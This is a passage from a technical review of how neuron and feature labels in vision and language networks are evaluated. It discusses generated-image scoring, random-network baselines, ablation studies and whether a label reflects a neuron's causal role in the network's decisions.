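3. Calculate the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a control photograph does (the AUC), and the difference between the two mean activations.

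Output neurons provide a first test of whether the method can recognise a correct label, because their class names are known. In four networks, the true names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names had between 0.44 and 0.49, close to the chance level of 0.5. In the second-to-last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, where the correct labels are unknown, labels from INVERT averaged 0.96, those from CLIP-Dissect 0.95 and those from MILAN 0.44. This comparison favours INVERT, which chooses its labels by AUC, and disadvantages MILAN, which often produces phrases that are hard to draw, such as "white areas".

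Scoring labels with generated images favours narrow labels. Suppose a neuron responds equally to all dogs but is labelled "poodle". Every generated poodle activates the neuron, so the label scores as well as "dog" would. "Animal" scores worse, because some of the pictures show cats or birds. Likewise, "cat face" alone would score very well for a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts.

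This happens because the only labels available are the prompts. Nobody has marked which control photographs contain dogs, so researchers can't count the dogs that the label "poodle" leaves out. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such evaluations fail the missing-labels test and should not be used alone. These evaluations roughly measure P(firing | concept), and estimating P(concept | firing) as well would require annotated photographs.

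In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), Ji, Hu and colleagues use generated images to discard labels. They first keep only neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times the median, since the others show no clear preference. They then group each neuron's top images, propose labels for each group, and generate pictures from every label. A label's activation rate is the share of its pictures on which the neuron's activation exceeds the top 1% level for ordinary images. For one neuron, the label "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98, while a label about small round beards, also taken from the neuron's top images, had a rate of only 0.26. The second label probably describes a feature that the top images happened to share.

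| Method, on an ImageNet ResNet-50 | Mean activation rate |
|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45% |
| MILAN | 46% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 51% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 55–58% |
| Ji and colleagues, without verification | 73% |
| Ji and colleagues, with verification | 86% |

The comparison with the last row is unfair because Ji and colleagues discard every label whose rate is below the initial mean and then average the rest. If four labels had rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, this would raise the average from 0.6 to 0.9 without improving any label. Discarding poor labels is still useful, because leaving a neuron unlabelled may be better than giving it a misleading label, but the other methods would also score higher if they could drop their worst results. An unbiased score for the retained labels would require a new set of generated images.

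The 45% for Network Dissection is more encouraging than it looks. By definition, only 1% of ordinary images pass the threshold, so labels unrelated to their neurons should score near 1%, unless generated pictures generally activate neurons unusually strongly. *CoSy* found that output neurons respond only slightly more to generated pictures than to photographs of the same class. However, the average doesn't show how many labels are right, because it could come from a mixture of very good and very bad ones.

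Generated images also work less well for unusual material. CLIP-Dissect's activation rate was 43% on a network trained with satellite images and 57% on one trained with ordinary pictures of places. The generator's pictures looked quite different from real aerial views, so a low rate could result from either a wrong label or an unrealistic picture.

### Are most matches due to chance?

The best evidence that they are not comes from an experiment in the original Network Dissection paper. Bau and colleagues took the 256 neurons in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on places and replaced them with 256 random mixtures. If f(x) is the list of 256 activations at one location, the new list is

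r = Q f(x)

where Q is a random rotation matrix. Each new "neuron" is a weighted sum of all the old ones. No information is lost, because the inverse rotation recovers the original activations exactly, and a network that applied it would classify every image as before.

The mixtures then went through the same labelling procedure, with the same images, concepts and cut-off of 0.04. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. If matches came mainly from a lenient cut-off and a long list of concepts, the mixtures should have matched about as many concepts as the real neurons. Individual neurons in this layer therefore match concepts far better than arbitrary directions do, and chance can't explain most of the variety in their labels.

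The earlier BERT result, in which people found patterns in random mixtures about as often as in single neurons, is compatible with this. People could report any theme they noticed in ten sentences, whereas a mixture in AlexNet had to overlap with a particular concept mask across the whole dataset.

Random mixtures still carry what the network has learned. If a concept such as sky changes the activations of many neurons at once, many mixtures will respond to it too, and some of their matches will be real. The remaining 20% is therefore not an estimate of how often real neurons get a label by chance. It also counts distinct concepts rather than neurons. If 100 mixtures all matched "sky", they would add only one to the total, so the number of mixtures with a label could have fallen by much less than 80%.

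The rotation test also can't detect labels that arise because concepts occur together. A neuron that responds to taps but is labelled "sink" would probably lose its match after rotation, just as a true sink detector would. The result describes the whole layer, so it doesn't show which individual labels to trust.

Researchers can also compare a trained network with an untrained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on normal models and on copies with random weights, and had another language model describe the resulting features. They scored each description by how well the language model could use it to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated the feature.

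In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. The descriptions of the random networks' features could still be accurate, because those features tended to respond to one or a few words, which is easy to describe. As a check, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's usual input with new random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. A random network can evidently preserve enough of its input's structure to produce features with accurate labels, even though it has learned nothing.

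*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found a clearer difference between trained and random networks when testing the dimensions of language models directly, without sparse autoencoders. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, features in Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.801 on average in the trained model and 0.608 in a random copy. None of the 175 features tested in the random copy reached the study's threshold of 0.75, compared with 11 of 175 in a random copy of Mistral 7B. How well a score separates trained from random networks therefore depends on both the method and the model.

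These results don't transfer directly to vision neurons and concept masks. The closest evidence for those comes from La Rosa and colleagues, who found default labels in untrained networks, mostly combinations of colours and very common things. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline. For Network Dissection, this would take little extra work. Researchers would randomise the weights, label the neurons again with the same images, and count how many of the new scores exceed 0.04.

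## Whether a label says what the neuron does in the network

A neuron can have a label that is accurate, specific and stable across datasets, and still have no effect on the network's answers. This matters because people often want labels in order to learn how a network reaches its decisions, for example whether a scene classifier recognises bedrooms by their beds.

### From firing to function

Getting from the label "bed" to a conclusion about how the network works takes three premises:

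1. The neuron fires on beds.
2. The neuron's activation affects later layers.
3. Later layers use the activation as evidence of a bed, so it raises the scores of classes such as "bedroom".

The conclusion is that the network relies on beds to recognise bedrooms. Concept labelling tests the first premise, which is about what makes the neuron fire, but not the second and third, which are about what its firing causes.

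Suppose four neurons in a network's last hidden layer each have an activation of 2 when a picture shows a bed and 0 when it doesn't. The score for "bedroom" is the sum of the four activations, each multiplied by a weight. The closest rival class, "living room", has a score of 3.

| Neuron | Weight for "bedroom" | Contribution when a bed is present | "Bedroom" score without this neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
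| A | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| D | −1 | −2 | 12 |

With all four neurons in place, "bedroom" scores 10 and wins. The label "bed" is correct for every neuron, but C has no effect on the score and D lowers it. Removing A or B alone leaves "bedroom" ahead by 4 to 3. Removing both lowers its score to −2, and the answer changes to "living room". Someone who removed one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need to detect beds to recognise this bedroom.

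Uneven weights like these are possible because the four neurons carry the same information. Only the sum of their weights, which is 5, affects the score, so many ways of dividing that sum among the neurons give the same answers.

### Removing one neuron at a time

The usual test of the second premise is ablation, which means setting a neuron's output to zero, or to another constant, and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They studied a small network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10's ten kinds of object, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. For each neuron they calculated

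selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for one class and 1 for the rest has a selectivity of 0.5.

They then set each neuron to zero and recorded the change in the network's error on test images. In the digit network, selectivity had almost no relation to importance (a rank correlation of 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. This negative relation came mostly from the early layers and was absent in later ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that analysing highly selective neurons to understand a network could be misleading.

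But class selectivity is different from matching a concept. Suppose a neuron detects trees perfectly, and trees appear in every picture of half of the 365 scene classes. Its class selectivity is only about 0.33, even though the label "tree" fits it very well. Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features, so their result may not extend to feature selectivity.

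Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and also measured accuracy for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. In the fifth layer of the AlexNet trained on Places, neuron 115 responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in that layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

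These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, who measured overall accuracy rather than accuracy on a single class. Each class has the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers that average by 23 / 365, or 0.06 points. The waterfall neuron's 50-point loss lowers it by only 0.14 points, and small gains in other classes can offset part of that. Removing a neuron that serves one class can therefore lower overall accuracy only slightly, though removing one that serves many classes can lower it more.

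Zhou and colleagues found both patterns in the same AlexNet. Removing a more selective neuron reduced overall accuracy less, as in the earlier study, but caused a larger drop in the class it affected most. IoU also correlated with the drop in the worst-affected class, though more weakly than class selectivity did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that neurons matching a concept contribute to many classes, which is plausible for a concept such as a bed.

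The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will overstate a neuron's effect, just as the best of 1,197 IoU scores overstates a match. Each class had 200 test images. If removing a neuron corrected 10 and spoiled 10 on average by chance, the largest drop among the 365 classes would typically be between 6 and 7 points. Drops of 23 or 50 points are too large for this explanation, and the affected classes also fit what the neurons respond to. Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of neurons, which caused smaller drops in the worst-affected class than removing actual neurons did.

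They also tested whether concept scores predict a neuron's role. They trained a simple classifier on the fifth-layer neurons of three AlexNets, using each neuron's IoU with every Broden concept to predict which class removing the neuron would hurt most. On neurons from two other AlexNets, it predicted the right class 38.67% of the time. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, so concept scores carry information about function. But the prediction was wrong for most neurons, and it used the full list of scores, which contains much more information than a single label. Broden's concepts also include many scene names, some of which are close to the class names.

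Training partly determines how much a network depends on any one neuron. When Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with half of its fifth-layer neurons randomly switched off at each step, removing any one of them afterwards did much less damage to accuracy on particular classes. The layer also had far fewer neurons that matched a concept, and the network's overall accuracy was 2% lower.

The measured importance of a neuron also depends on which constant replaces its output. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing neurons at their average activation harmed the network's performance more than setting them to zero.

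### Removing groups of neurons

Removing several neurons together deals with some of the redundancy in the bed example. Bau and colleagues (2020) did this for the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on places. For each class, they ranked the neurons by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to tell that class from all others. They ranked the neurons on training images and measured the effects of removal on separate images, which avoids the selection problem described above.

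For "ski resort", the four most important neurons had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| all except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

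Across the 365 classes, removing the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. A small group of neurons therefore accounts for most of this layer's contribution to recognising a given class.

This experiment selected neurons by their effects and looked up their labels afterwards. It shows that important neurons can have sensible labels, but an auditor who starts with a label needs to know whether neurons with good labels are important. Bau and colleagues also found that neurons ranked among the four most important for many classes had higher IoUs than neurons that mattered to one class or none. This is some evidence that better-labelled neurons tend to be more important, but a trend across the layer doesn't show whether a particular neuron is.

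The third premise is harder to test by ablation. If removing a "snow" neuron hurts the recognition of ski resorts, later layers could be using it as evidence of snow, or of anything else it responds to in those pictures. Bau and colleagues provide a partial test using pictures with tiny changes designed to fool the network. When these changes made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, the snow, mountain, house and tree neurons became less active, while neurons for beds, heads and sofas became more active in places where no such objects appeared. Across 1,000 altered pictures, the neurons that changed most were those important to the original class or to the false one. This fits the idea that later layers treat the bed neurons' activations as evidence of a bed. However, the changes affected many neurons at once, so they don't isolate the effect of any one.

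The same study gives more direct evidence from a network that generates pictures. In a generator, a neuron's activation comes before the picture, so a match with trees in the output could mean that the neuron helps to draw them. The researchers chose 20 neurons for their IoU with trees and switched them off in a model that draws churches. Over 10,000 pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, as their label had predicted, while the buildings remained and the model filled in parts that the trees had hidden.

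Even in this model, the effect depended on context. Switching on 20 "door" neurons added a door to a building, especially where there had been a window, but almost never to a tree or the sky. Correct labels for those neurons would not be enough to predict where a door would appear, because that depends on how later layers combine the neurons' activations with others.

### Training a network to do without selective neurons

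Ablation shows how a finished network copes with losing a neuron, but it doesn't show whether the network had to develop such neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, investigated this by changing the training. Training normally minimises an error term, and they subtracted a second term from it:

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

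A negative α penalises class-selective neurons and a positive α rewards them. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| α | Mean class selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as with ordinary training |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% when the strength, α, was 5. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, training against selectivity could reduce it about 20-fold while lowering accuracy by only 2 points. The most selective weighted mixtures of neurons that the search found were less selective too, so the training seems to have reduced selectivity more generally rather than just moving it from single neurons to mixtures.

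A network trained under the penalty can therefore classify images well without many class-selective neurons. An ordinary network learns a different solution, and if it depends on a waterfall neuron, it will still fail on waterfalls when that neuron is removed. The experiment also measured selectivity for classes, so it doesn't show whether a network could do without neurons that match concepts such as "tree".

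Leavitt and Morcos warn that ablation can be misleading when several neurons carry the same property, because removing one of them has little effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports such redundancy in trained networks, where several features appeared in more than one neuron. Some neurons mattered to most classes, some only to particular classes and some to none.

### Concepts carried by many neurons together

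Redundant copies are one way to spread a concept over several neurons. Another is for each neuron to carry only part of the information. *Net2Vec* measured how much better a group of neurons can identify a concept than the best single neuron. For each Broden concept, it learned a weight for every neuron in a layer and predicted the concept wherever the weighted sum of firing neurons was high enough:

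predicted mask = the locations where Σ wₖ × fireₖ > 0

Here fireₖ is 1 if neuron k's activation is above its usual threshold at that location, and 0 otherwise. Using a single neuron is the same as setting all the other weights to zero.

In the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the weighted combination matched or beat the best single neuron for 75.7% of concepts when outlining the concept, and for 88.1% when only detecting whether an image contained it. Both were measured on images held back from training, so the extra weights don't guarantee a better score. Many of the concepts for which the combination did worse had very few example images, and the learned weights probably fitted those examples too closely.

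Performance at outlining concepts peaked at about 8 neurons for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The best single neuron for "dog" failed to overlap with the dog at all in many pictures, often because its activation never reached the threshold. A neuron labelled "dog" may therefore be the best dog detector in its layer and still miss many dogs that the layer as a whole can detect.

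Individual neurons also contributed to several concepts. One was the best single neuron for sheep, horses and cows, and seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals. Removing it to test how much the network relies on the concept of sheep would also affect the concepts of horses and cows.

*Net2Vec* shows what information a layer contains, but not whether later layers use it. The weights were learned for a separate detector, and the network itself may combine its neurons differently. The results do explain why removing one labelled neuron can be a poor test of whether the network relies on the concept.

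### Accuracy while a neuron fires

Mu and Andreas studied neurons' function in two other ways. They first tested whether a network is more accurate on inputs that make a well-described neuron fire. In their ResNet-18 trained on places, the correlation between a neuron's IoU and the network's accuracy when the neuron fired was 0.31.

Mu and Andreas ran the same analysis on a language model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The concepts were mostly single words and parts of speech. The better a neuron's description fitted, the less accurate the model tended to be while the neuron fired (correlation −0.60). They explain that a simple rule about words is usually a poor shortcut for this task, so a neuron that such a rule describes well probably reflects the model's reliance on a poor shortcut.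 A high IoU can therefore go with either higher or lower accuracy, depending on which concepts are available.

Neither correlation shows that the neurons caused the right or wrong answers. Neuron C in the bed example has an IoU of 1 and fires on bedroom pictures. If A and B make the network good at recognising bedrooms, it is accurate whenever C fires, even though C has no effect on the score. The positive correlation could also arise because pictures with clearly visible, familiar objects are easier to classify.

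### Editing images to match a label

The second approach was to change the input. Mu and Andreas studied the last hidden layer, where each neuron has one weight for each class, so they could list the neurons that raise a class's score most. One of the top neurons for "clean room", a dust-free laboratory or factory space, had a label that included igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Three other networks trained on the same scenes did not make this mistake, which suggests the link between igloos and clean rooms is specific to this network.

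The label "igloo" accurately describes part of what makes this neuron fire, but a reader wouldn't guess from it that the neuron helps the network recognise clean rooms.

Mu and Andreas did the same with sentences. Neuron 39 in the language model fires when the second sentence contains "nobody", and its weights favour the answer "contradiction". In one pair, the first sentence describes three women preparing a meal. They changed the second from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The correct answer became "neither", but the model answered "contradiction", as one would expect from the neuron's label and weights.

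These edits are stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed one thing and predicted the result beforehand. They used the label to choose the edit and the output weights to determine which answer would become more likely, so the prediction depended on all three premises. If the label had been wrong, or the neuron had no influence, they would have had no particular reason to expect an igloo to produce the answer "clean room".

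The published edits are selected examples, so they don't show how often a label leads to a successful prediction. Some were sensitive to the size and position of the pasted object, and the network usually kept its original answer if the object was too small. Pasting in an igloo also changes the activations of many other neurons, so a stricter test would paste it in with the neuron switched off. If the answer went back to "corridor", the neuron would be necessary for the mistake. Mu and Andreas advise against treating neuron labels as causal proof in high-stakes settings.

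### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts are often harder to detect than the classes they are used to explain. One might expect the opposite if, for example, a network recognises bathrooms by first finding toilets. They trained a simple detector for each Broden concept on the activations of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They scored the detectors by normalised average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks pictures with the concept above pictures without it, adjusted for how common the concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes of a network trained on places.

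They also looked at ten scene classes and the five concepts that contributed most to an existing method's explanation of each class. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to detect than the class itself. Three of the ten show how much this varied:

| Class | Score for the class | Scores for the concepts in its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| bathroom | 43.3% | toilet 39.9%, shower 18.8%, countertop 12.6%, bathtub 11.1%, screen door 9.6% |
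| kitchen | 33.9% | work surface 24.8%, stove 18.2%, cabinet 10.3%, refrigerator 8.8%, doorframe 2.8% |
| water park | 38.3% | roller coaster 73.0%, hot tub 59.1%, playground 44.9%, ride 38.0%, swimming pool 36.7% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues' result gives a reason to doubt the third premise for some neurons, although their experiment did not test neurons. Suppose a neuron in a scene classifier has the label "bathtub". If bathtubs are much harder to detect than bathrooms, the neuron may be responding to bathrooms, perhaps to tiles and white surfaces, and matching bathtubs because they are usually in bathrooms. The network would then be using the neuron as evidence of a bathroom without first identifying a bathtub.

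Ramaswamy and colleagues go further and require a correct explanation to use concepts that are easy to learn. That requirement seems too strong, because several unreliable clues can add up to a reliable answer. If five independent detectors are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. A network could recognise kitchens from stoves, cabinets and refrigerators even if it detected each of them less reliably than kitchens. The comparison also favours the classes, since the scene network learned from thousands of pictures of each class, while many Broden concepts have only a few dozen. Low scores are therefore a reason to test a neuron's role further, by editing images or removing neurons, but they don't show that its label is wrong.

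### Describing a neuron by its effects

Some recent methods describe what a neuron or feature does to the output as well as what activates it. Most of the examples here come from language models, which choose among words, so their output weights can directly supply words for a description. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue that the concept a feature represents depends on both what activates it and how it affects the output. They found that descriptions based on outputs were often more abstract than those based on inputs, and that combining the two gave more faithful descriptions.

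Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, developed two methods for transcoders, which replace a block of a language model's neurons with a larger set of rarely active features. The first, WeightLens, finds candidate words from a feature's weights in three steps:

1. Multiply the feature's input weights by the model's numerical representation of each word or word fragment, and keep those with unusually high results.
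2. Add the words already found for earlier features that have unusually strong connections to this one.
3. Run each candidate through the model on its own, and keep it only if it activates the feature.

The method can also multiply the feature's output weights by the model's output vocabulary to list the words the feature makes more likely. This doesn't require a probe dataset of example texts. However, it produced checked descriptions for only 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B, because many features depend on context.

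The second method, CircuitLens, traces which earlier words activated a feature and which later words it helped to produce. One feature in Gemma-2-2B fires on words such as "on", but its main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of". A label based only on its activations would miss this effect. However, descriptions from every method tested scored low on predicting a single feature's effects, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute largely to redundancy. They tested both methods only on language models, and on transcoder features rather than the models' own neurons.

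*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), which also studies language models, has a language model write descriptions from both kinds of evidence. Its instructions distinguish features best described by their inputs, features that consistently promote certain outputs, and features in between. The annotating model is told to rely mainly on inputs, because the list of promoted words can be noisy.

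*LINE* (2026), a recent method for vision networks, writes text descriptions of neurons from their activations on images, so it addresses only the first premise. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) examines whether neurons with large weights play a dominant role in an image classifier's decisions. The ablation results of Zhou and colleagues give some support for this. The sum of a neuron's absolute input weights was related to how much removing the neuron harmed overall accuracy and the worst-affected class. This sum indicates how much a neuron matters, but not which decisions it affects.

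In a classifier's last hidden layer, researchers can, as Mu and Andreas did, read a neuron's effect on each class from the output weights. They could print each neuron's label next to the classes whose scores it raises most. If they saw "igloo" beside "clean room", they would know to look at that neuron more closely. In earlier layers, a neuron's effect on each class is harder to determine because it passes through other neurons and can change from one picture to the next.
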